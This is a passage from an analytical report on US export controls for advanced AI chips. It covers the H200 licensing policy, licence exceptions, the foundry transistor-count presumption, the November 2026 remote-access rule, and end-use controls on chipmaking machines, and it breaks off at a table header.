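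Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a slower version of the RTX 4090 that it made for China, has a TPP of about 4,700 and a die of 609 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.7. A data-centre chip with those figures would fall under 3A090.a, because its TPP is over 1,600 and its density is over 5.92. The 4090D is not covered because it is a gaming card. Two cards with identical silicon can need different treatment because of how their maker designed and advertised them.

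A manufacturer can easily apply this test because it knows whether it built a card with display outputs for a desktop PC or with cooling for a server rack. The test covers chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by removing data centres from a server chip's brochure. But the test does not prevent a buyer from filling a data centre with gaming cards. The buyer's plan does not change how the card is classified, though the end-use controls still apply if the seller knows of a use they cover, such as a Chinese supercomputer.

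The phrase is harder to apply to a chip that suits several markets, such as workstations, factory robots and small servers. It does not require data centres to be the chip's only or main purpose, so a cautious company would treat even a secondary data-centre market as enough to meet it. In 2023 BIS asked the public for a more specific way to define chips that were not meant for data centres.

The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that one of BIS's technical advisory committees discuss more precise technical limits. It also proposed an exemption for mass-market chips, modeled on an existing rule for software. The exemption would cover products that shops sell from stock without restriction and that customers can install without much help. An inspector could check how a product is sold more easily than what its manufacturer intended, but a smuggler could also buy it in a shop. The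 association argued that nobody can effectively control such products, much as the government had said of ordinary computers in the 1990s.

It also wanted BIS to define a data centre as a facility providing "shared access to applications and data" through complex computing, network and storage equipment. It said this would separate data centres in which several tenants train AI models from the smaller systems that run models in many other places. If BIS read "shared" to mean shared between tenants, the definition could exclude a building where an AI company trains its own models, because it has no tenants. The definition would also leave open how to classify a chip designed for both data centres and smaller systems. As an alternative, the association suggested defining data centres by technical limits, as the EAR do for supercomputers. In August 2026 the entry still used the original phrase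 and did not define a data centre.

The association also objected to the density limit. It saw no logical reason to deny a licence exception to a data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 just because its density was 5.92 or more, since BIS had already decided that other chips below 4,800 needed no control. The best answer is that data centres combine chips, so without the density limit a manufacturer could split a chip with a TPP of 8,000 into two half-sized chips with a TPP of 4,000 each and sell both under the easier rules. Gamers have little use for thousands of connected chips, so BIS has a reason to treat the gaming and data-centre markets differently.

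The purpose test works least well for a contract chip factory, which has its client's design files and can estimate the number of transistors but may not know where the client intends to sell the chip. The presumption in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule therefore covers a chip's purpose as well as its performance.

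## Licences, exceptions and presumptions as ways to get information

When a seller or chip factory doesn't know something about a product or its use, American law handles the missing information in three ways. Under a licence requirement, the seller tells officials what it knows and waits for their answer. Under a licence exception, it can ship without waiting if it meets published conditions. Under a presumption, it must treat the unknown fact as true until someone produces specified evidence against it.

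### What a licence application adds

A licence application names the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS passes it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which may know things about the buyer that the seller does not. A 1995 executive order gives BIS nine days to refer an application and the other departments 30 days to recommend an answer. The government is supposed to decide within 90 days or send the case to the president, but time spent waiting for more information does not count. If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs their committee decides, and a department that objects must appeal to more senior officials.

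A licence covers only the parties and uses in the application. Under section 750.7 of the EAR, it is void from the day of issue if someone obtained it by making a false statement or concealing an important fact. As written, this includes a licence that an honest exporter obtained by repeating its buyer's lie.

### The January 2026 policy on the H200

Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse. Under the policy published that month in the Federal Register (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence, but officials decide those applications case by case.

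BIS gives two examples of chips within these limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) but faster memory. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,920, only 0.4 per cent below the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 is far above the limit, at about 36,000.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial if the same chips would ship directly from Taiwan to China, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data centre in a third country. They also presume denial if the exporter does not certify, or promise to certify before shipment, that it meets a long list of conditions.

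| What the exporter must provide or confirm | Who has the facts | Can anyone check it after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed, memory capacity and peak power, with reasons for any changes since launch | The manufacturer | Yes, by testing a chip |
| A test of every shipment by an independent American laboratory | The laboratory | Yes, from its certificate |
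| The number of these chips shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there | The manufacturer | Yes, from sales records |
| Total TPP sent to China and Macau of no more than half the total shipped to those American customers since launch | The manufacturer | Yes, from sales records |
| No delay to American orders, and no factory capacity diverted from chips for American users | The manufacturer and its chip factory | Delays, mostly; diverted capacity, hardly |
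| No military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction use, and no barred party as buyer or remote user | The buyer | Only with access to the data centre and its records |
| The buyer's procedures for screening remote users | The buyer | The document, yes; whether staff follow it, only from access logs |
| A list of remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran | The buyer | Only from contracts and access logs |
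| If the buyer rents out computing power, no transfer of the resulting model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, and no remote access to the resulting algorithms for barred parties | The buyer and its customers | Hardly, because files are easy to copy |
| The physical security of the site | The buyer | Yes, if inspectors can visit |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch. This protects against a manufacturer that ships a more powerful chip than it described, but the test cannot show how the buyer uses the chips because it takes place before they are in use.

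The cap on volume also makes it hard to sell another chip designed only for China, as the H20 was. The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a new chip with no American sales. BIS adds in its summary of the rule that the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

BIS can audit American sales records without China's cooperation. The condition on factory capacity is harder to check because it depends on what the factory would otherwise have made. Most of the conditions meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military depend on facts inside China.

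In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) make this their main criticism of the conditions. They note that someone can move the chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that military-civil fusion blurs the distinction the conditions are supposed to make. They expect the policy's success to depend less on how strict the conditions look than on whether anyone can audit them in China.

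BIS presents the policy as a way to secure American leadership in AI. It says the conditions will make the exports more transparent and prevent China's advanced computing capability from exceeding America's. It also promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but doesn't name one that would work in a Chinese data centre.

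The volume cap still applies if the conditions on use fail, but it is loose. It is based on every chip shipped to American customers since launch, even though, as Tang and Tran note, American data centres are already retiring their H200s. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also doubt that the sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, which they take to be the policy's long-term aim, citing reports that Beijing has sometimes required companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing foreign ones.

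### What happened to the H200 applications

Licence applications are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of some in November 2026. According to its release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Some applications for the other 2.5 million chips may still have been pending, so BIS had not necessarily refused them all.

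All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Being listed does not by itself break the condition on military users, because the EAR define "military end user" separately. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, BIS approved large sales to companies that the Pentagon considered, or would soon consider, linked to the Chinese military.

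The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries for some sales. If so, the applications gave officials the names of suspicious companies before the chips left. An end-use control would have done this only if Nvidia had become suspicious first.

That information is of little use if officials are under pressure to approve sales anyway. In *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two unnamed sources said he had told them to approve some exports over other departments' objections. The government also had a financial interest, because Nvidia had agreed to pay it 25 per cent of its H200 sales to China. Tang and Tran describe the payment as a tariff, which the government can collect because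 the chips have to pass through an American laboratory on their way from Taiwan.

The number of approvals is a poor guide to how many chips arrived. The released records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China grants case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*,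 2026). For much of 2026, Beijing's import policy limited the trade more than the American conditions did.

### Exceptions for notified chips and vetted data centres

With a licence exception, the seller decides whether the sale meets the conditions. Officials might not review the sale until afterwards, if at all. If the seller is wrong about a condition, it has made an unlicensed export.

BIS has often kept some review of AI chip exports. In October 2023 it created an exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for weaker data-centre chips and for powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. A seller must give BIS 25 days' notice before using the exception for a customer in China, and officials use that time to decide whether to require a full licence application. The notice lets them check the buyer's name against their intelligence, much as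 they do in licensing, but with less time and usually less information.

For large data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from reviewing each sale to reviewing the customer. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes an authorisation for "validated end users" that lets American exporters ship to a vetted data centre without applying for a licence each time. The host country must also assure the United States that the technology will be secure. An approved centre can receive nearly everything it needs from the control list, except for military items in the "600 series". In return, it must keep an inventory of what it receives, report regularly to BIS and admit American inspectors.

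An ordinary licence rests on what officials knew when they granted it, but a vetted data centre has to keep supplying information, which can help officials learn about facts that arose after the sale. The centre has a reason to be honest because BIS can withdraw its authorisation, though that reason weakens once it has all the chips it needs.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised this authorisation and created three new exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. One, for small orders, allowed a buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A seller could not see what the buyer had ordered from other suppliers and had to rely on the buyer's certificate. In November 2026 BIS removed several exceptions from the rule, which was not being enforced.

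The licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing was kept, as Morrison Foerster notes. It lets private companies outside the embargoed countries and Macau receive controlled chips without a licence if they are not Chinese-owned and the "ultimate end use" is to develop, produce or store such products. For example, an American company can send chips to a Malaysian factory that builds servers. Without the exception, the new licence requirement for Malaysia would delay ordinary manufacturing.

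But the exception again requires the exporter to know what the chips are for, which the control list was supposed to make unnecessary. If the Malaysian factory takes 1,000 chips and puts 950 of them into servers for customers, it may be using the other 50 to test new designs, which the exception allows, or to run its own AI models, which it doesn't. The exporter can't tell which from its order records. Storage is an even weaker test, because a chip in a warehouse isn't being used yet and smugglers also need to store chips.

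### The foundry presumption

Foundries, which make chips for other companies, used to rely largely on their clients to say how powerful the chips were. In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained why this had failed. A client could lie about performance, and its contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design file. Even with the file, the foundry could struggle to work out the chip's performance. BIS had told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090.

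In a prominent case a few months earlier, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a piece of silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC then reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer for which it had made a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

BIS's rule covers logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and any with three-dimensional transistors. Phone and car chips can meet this description as easily as AI chips. A foundry or packaging company that exports one must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. In the original version, any of the following was enough to overcome the presumption:

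- BIS had approved the chip's designer. The initial list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. BIS also accepted "authorised" designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries, if they had no parent in an embargoed country or Macau and the foundry reported on them every quarter. Since 13 April 2026 such a designer has had to apply for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies.
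- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries and Macau, and attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies did the packaging and made the same attestation.

The limit is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

The foundry calculates the number of transistors on each die by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. The total for a package is the sum of the figures for all its dies. If the process fits 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres has 28 billion, which is under the limit. But if a packaging company puts two of these dies side by side, the package has 56 billion, which is well over it. This is why BIS wants the figure from a company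 that sees the finished package.

The number of transistors is only a rough guide to a chip's purpose. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, has 92 billion, more than the 80 billion in an H100. Apple avoids the presumption because BIS has approved it as a designer, but a start-up with a similar laptop chip might need a licence. The count can also miss data-centre chips. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip without high-bandwidth memory, has a performance density high enough for 3A090.a. Its transistor count, about 36 billion, is over the limit now but would be under it in 2029. The L4 would still need a licence for China, because overcoming the presumption does not change whether a chip meets 3A090.a, but a foundry making a similar chip for a dishonest client would no longer have the transistor count as a warning.

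The presumption depends on facts that the foundry or packaging company can establish (the process, the area of silicon, the number of dies and whether a name is on a list) rather than on the client's plans. A foundry that cannot get the evidence has to treat the chip as controlled, so it has a reason to ask before it accepts the order. The foundry can still rely on the client's word if BIS has approved the client as a designer, which is why BIS examines applicants' ownership and compliance records and can remove approved designers from the list.

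In November 2026 BIS gave designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. The Korean trade press described it as a sharp cut in the use of approved packaging companies. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, wrote that the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms could lose business.

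The change makes the test less objective. A package with 20 billion transistors has the same transistor count whether its designer is in Malaysia or Germany, and BIS had said in 2025 that a package under the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. BIS now wants "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use foreign foundries, so for many of them a low count is no longer enough. A Malaysian designer of harmless chips will have to get BIS's approval or wait for its foundry to get a licence. In exchange, officials learn who the designer is and who owns it, which they could not learn from a transistor count.

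### Delay, cost and error

Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had left thousands of licence applications waiting, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. In the 2023 fiscal year, the latest for which BIS had posted figures, it handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days each and refused 2 per cent.

The new chip rules add few applications to that total. BIS expected the foundry rule to add 375 a year and the H200 policy 100, together about 1 per cent of the 2023 figure. But each one can take much more work than an ordinary application. BIS estimates that filling in an application takes 29.7 minutes, which is almost certainly too short for collecting a Chinese cloud company's customer list or proving that no American order will be late.

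| | Licence | Exception | Foundry presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 38 days on average in 2023, and much longer in a backlog | None for most sales, 25 days for notified chips, and a long review before a data centre's first order | None if the evidence is ready; otherwise the time it takes to get a licence |
| Main cost | Preparing and reviewing each application | Keeping proof that each sale met the conditions | Packaging records, reports on designers and applications for approval |
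| Likely mistake | Officials believe a false account of the use, or hold up a harmless sale | The seller misreads a condition and nobody notices | A harmless chip counts as an AI chip |
| Whose honesty matters most | The buyer's | The seller's, or the vetted data centre's | The foundry's, the packaging company's or the approved designer's |

For exporters, delay can matter more than the risk of refusal. A buyer that needs servers this quarter may not wait for an American licence, even one that BIS is almost certain to grant. BIS can shorten the wait by hiring more licensing officers, but the new officers would be no better able than the current ones to find out what happens inside a data centre in China.

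A presumption avoids most of the delay, but it works only where a measurable fact is closely connected to the danger. The number of transistors in a package is a tolerable sign that a chip could train AI models, but there is no equivalent sign of who will rent a server.

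## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip can often rent one. It signs a contract with a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, sends its data and code over the internet, and downloads the trained model weeks later. The chips stay outside China, so a licence requirement for shipping them there does not prevent this.

For years BIS treated such rentals as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. It likewise took the view that a foreign customer's use of a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the customer could not download the program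 or receive its code.

A business in selling remote access grew on this basis. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would violate export controls. But under BIS's opinions, renting out the chips in Malaysia was generally lawful.

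### BIS's statements of May 2025 and May 2026

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement left the 2009 opinion in place but warned that existing catch-all controls could apply to some rentals. A seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that already had the chips might need one before using them that way.

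The seller therefore had to know who the cloud company's customer was, that the customer would train a model, and what the model was for. Few sellers would know all of this. The statement was also limited to training, although a military user may gain as much from running a finished model.

BIS's statement of 31 May 2026 dealt with buying chips, not renting them. Since November 2023, chip sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary had needed a licence, as sales to its parent did. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide one. BIS then declined to enforce the worldwide requirement, and exporters asked whether the old one still applied. BIS said it did. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, reported this answer as a change that would stop Chinese firms from buying Nvidia chips abroad. According to BIS, however, those purchases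 had needed licences all along, so a seller that had read the non-enforcement policy too broadly might already have broken the law. BIS did allow "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

After that, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore clearly could not buy 1,000 H100s without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Singaporean company in the same building.

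### How § 744.24 works

The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, addresses the rental indirectly, by keeping the licence requirement on the chips. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, in line with an executive order.

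According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips under ECCN 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory sold separately), computers under ECCN 4A090, and some related items, software and technology. A Taiwanese company cannot escape the rule by putting a controlled American chip into an otherwise foreign server, because the allowance that exempts some foreign products with little American content does not apply here.

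§ 744.24 depends mostly on who the data centre's customers are and how much computing power they get, rather than on their purpose. Unlike the May 2025 statement, it does not require the seller to know whether the customer will train a model or whether the model has a military purpose. The customers' identities and computing power are still hard to establish, but an inspector could do so with the data centre's contracts and its customers' ownership records.

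"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP measures a chip's computing speed, so the limit translates directly into a number of chips.

| Chip | TPP of each | Most chips that stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

A data centre with eight H100s per server would cross the limit at its 95th server. As a check, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a quota of 790 million TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, which would put the new limit at about 760 chips.

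The duty to get a licence can also arise after delivery, as in the earlier case of the Malaysian data centre that took on a Chinese tenant. Otherwise a data centre could buy chips for local customers and look for Chinese customers once the chips had arrived.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is stronger against an operator that plans to expand than against one that has all the chips it wants and can get them repaired locally. Meeting the deadline depends partly on BIS, because the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

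Officials will review applications case by case. This makes renting easier than buying, since they normally refuse when a Chinese company wants advanced chips for its own data centre in a third country. One reason to treat the two differently is that an independent operator can cut off a tenant who breaks the rules, and a tenant with only a login cannot ship the chips to China. But the operator can't take back a model that the tenant has already trained and downloaded.

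### Two linked sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Japanese company has data centres in Osaka and Tokyo. It rents 500 H100s in Osaka to a Chinese games company and 300 in Tokyo to a Chinese carmaker:

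*Osaka: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP*

*Tokyo: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP*

*Together: 12,665,600 TPP*

If the sites share only an owner and a billing department, each is below the limit and neither needs a licence under § 744.24. If the company connects them in March 2027 so that jobs can move to Tokyo when Osaka is full, the combined figure is over the limit by 43 chips. The company then needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and no customer has changed. A manufacturer that has dealt only with the Tokyo site would have to ask about the customers in Osaka before selling that site another server.

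The company could end one contract, reduce the two by a total of 43 chips, or keep the sites separate. It would still have to decide which chips to count, because a cloud company often gives each job whichever chips are free. The carmaker may pay for 300 chips but draw on a pool of 5,000, and the whole pool might count if the test is how many chips the carmaker could use rather than how many it has paid for. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to send BIS comments on the threshold and how to calculate the total.

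Even if a seller counts the chips carefully, the limit doesn't account for how long the customer uses them, because TPP measures speed. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets as much computing as one that rents 7,570 for about five weeks, but only the shorter rental crosses the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the H100's computing speed. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s could do that work in about five months. The leading models of 2026 have needed far more computing than V3, which came out in December 2024, so the limit is a real obstacle to training at the frontier but a weaker one to training a good model slowly.

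A customer can also split its demand among several operators. Five unrelated data centres could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, giving it more than four times the threshold, without any of them needing a licence. That would work well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of a model, but training one model across all five would require the sites to exchange data constantly. If the customer set up the connections itself, the sites might count as linked, but the five operators might not know about each other.

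### What an operator cannot count

An operator can count its chips, look up their TPP and read its own contracts. It is much harder to establish who ultimately owns a tenant, who else is using the tenant's computing power, and what the tenant is running.

Sellers already have to ask who owns a buyer under the headquarters test, but an operator has to ask this about every tenant and keep checking. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean tenant in the middle of a three-year contract, the operator may cross the threshold without signing anything new. It also isn't always clear where a large company is headquartered. PDD Holdings, which owns the shopping app Temu, moved its principal office from Shanghai to Dublin in 2023, although most of its business was in China. An operator can't assume that BIS would treat the address on a company's filings as its headquarters.

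Resold computing power is harder to trace. A Singaporean cloud company might rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre and resell access to 800 of them in small accounts to Chinese start-ups. The rule covers indirect access, so it applies to those 800 chips, but the data centre deals only with the Singaporean company. It can forbid such resale in the contract and ask for a list of users, but checking that the list is complete requires audits and access records. ABC News reports that the rule requires data centres serving companies in China and similar countries to identify their end users. A data centre that sells through other cloud companies can do that only if those companies cooperate.

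The manufacturer has even less access to these facts than the data centre does. A data centre that has failed to discover a reseller's Chinese users cannot warn the manufacturer about them, so an honest manufacturer may lawfully supply a data centre that is over the limit.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS excluded them because, in its view, they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exclusion covers many ordinary uses of AI chips, but it also makes the requirement depend on what the customer is doing with the chips, which the rest of § 744.24 mostly avoids.

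Suppose a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s in Jakarta to recommend clips to Indonesian viewers. Their combined TPP is more than twice the threshold, but the exclusion covers this use. Because fewer people watch videos overnight, the company starts using 900 of the chips during those hours to train a language model. Those 900 have a combined TPP of more than 14 million, and the exclusion doesn't cover the training, even though the customer, the chips and the monthly bill haven't changed.

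ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also train leading Chinese language models. The recommender systems give such a company a lawful reason to rent thousands of chips abroad, and training language models is an obvious second use for those chips.

Looking at the software may not answer the question either. Older recommenders relied heavily on very large tables of data about users and products, so they looked quite different from language models. But in 2024 engineers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters, built on a modified transformer, the design behind most language models. It treats a user's past actions somewhat as a language model treats the words in a sentence. An operator that could see only the pattern of calculations and network traffic might struggle to tell such a recommender from a language model, and an operator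 that rents out whole servers often has no access to the customer's software.

Other cases are mixed. A shopping company might train a language model to read product reviews, use its output to improve recommendations, and later put the same model into a chatbot. Only the first use seems to be part of a recommender. If the exclusion depends on what the company intended when it trained the model, the operator would have to judge its customer's intentions. Nobody can apply the test at the time of training if it depends on what the company eventually does with the model.

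Operators can ask customers to declare their workloads, and perhaps run excluded work on separate servers that other jobs can't reach. But declarations are easy to falsify, and separate servers are expensive to leave idle overnight. BIS could have avoided the problem by excluding nothing and setting a higher threshold for everyone. That would have given retailers more room for their recommenders, but it would have given companies training language models the same extra room. The exclusion let BIS target the danger it was worried about more closely, but it made compliance much harder to inspect.

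### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule's other half requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It applies whoever will use the chips, unless they are for an American-owned company. Sellers that rely on this exclusion must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Most sellers can tell whether an order is going to Malaysia, and BIS can check a shipping record.

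Ownership still matters here, but a seller that lacks the facts has to apply for a licence, because in the five countries it needs one unless the buyer is American. Under § 744.24 a seller needs a licence if it knows of large Chinese customers, so the chips usually ship when the facts are missing. An American buyer will readily produce its ownership records to avoid the wait, but a company with a hidden Chinese parent has strong reason to withhold them.

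The two halves overlap, as the table shows for a seller that knows who the data centre's customers are.

| Data centre | No Chinese customers | Chinese customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Licence needed because of the country | Licence needed because of the country and the use |
| American company, in Malaysia | No licence, but reports to file | Licence needed because of the use |
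| Japanese company, in Japan | No licence | Licence needed because of the use |

The country requirement applies to some harmless sales. A Malaysian hospital group that wants chips for its own research has to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company operating in Malaysia does not. One argument for excluding American companies is that American officials can demand records from an American parent much more easily than from a Malaysian one. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, whether or not BIS intended that.

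Diverters can move to a sixth country, but the rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status for the country under American export controls. These threats give governments such as Malaysia's a reason to watch their own data centres, which they can inspect and BIS mostly cannot. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that Singapore was reviewing the rule.

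### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension" of its existing controls. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to own a cluster of chips, it makes little sense to let the subsidiary use an identical cluster nearby, owned by another company, without one. BIS says that access on this scale could help train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument is sound, because a model's abilities do not depend on who owned the chips that trained it, but it doesn't by itself justify a limit of 12 million TPP rather than 6 or 24 million.

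The timing had as much to do with politics. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. BIS's press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency. Who wrote the rule could matter to companies, because they will ask BIS what "linked" means.

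BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). As with the 2022 rule, advance notice would have given buyers time to stock up, but it would also have let operators point out problems with counting pooled chips or identifying recommenders before they had to comply. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing services need their licences, so many operators will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

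Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule. Operators that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think they were acting lawfully. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as past violations, a company applying for a licence to continue its service may have to hand over evidence against itself, which would discourage the disclosures that BIS needs.

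Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Because § 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, it does not appear to cover a data centre in Virginia that bought its chips in the United States and rents them to a company in Beijing. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which the House has passed, would go further and extend export controls to remote access itself. BIS could then regulate the rental wherever the chips were, but an operator in Virginia would find it as hard as one in Malaysia to learn who was behind a customer's account.

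## Chipmaking machines under end-use rules and countrywide bans

BIS applies both objective and end-use controls to chipmaking machines, often for the same buyers, so these machines come closest to allowing a comparison of the two. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the basic design of these controls dates from October 2022. A machine that is useful only for advanced chips needs a licence for any buyer in China, which officials normally refuse. A much larger group of machines, which can make both older and advanced chips, needs a licence only for certain uses or companies.

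An end-use control ought to work better for chipmaking machines than for rented computing. Few companies run chip plants, and a toolmaker's engineers usually see inside the plants because they install the machines and return to service them.

### What a toolmaker has to find out

The end-use control is § 744.23 of the EAR, which BIS publishes as *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the EAR, listed or not, if it knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a "facility" in China (or another D:5 country or Macau) that produces advanced-node chips. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names each one after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. The EAR count three kinds of chip as advanced:

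- processors and other logic chips made at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below, or with three-dimensional transistors;
- flash memory with 128 or more layers;
- working memory (DRAM) that exceeds BIS's limits for such chips.

The test applies to the building where production takes place, not to the machine. If a plant makes 95 per cent of its wafers (the silicon discs it cuts into chips) at 28 nanometres and 5 per cent at 7, an etching machine for the 28-nanometre line still needs a licence. The toolmaker doesn't have to work out which wafers each machine will process, and could hardly do so, because the plant's staff can change that overnight.

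The table applies the rule to a Chinese-owned plant that is not on the Entity List.

| Product | The plant makes only older chips | The plant makes advanced chips | The seller does not know which |
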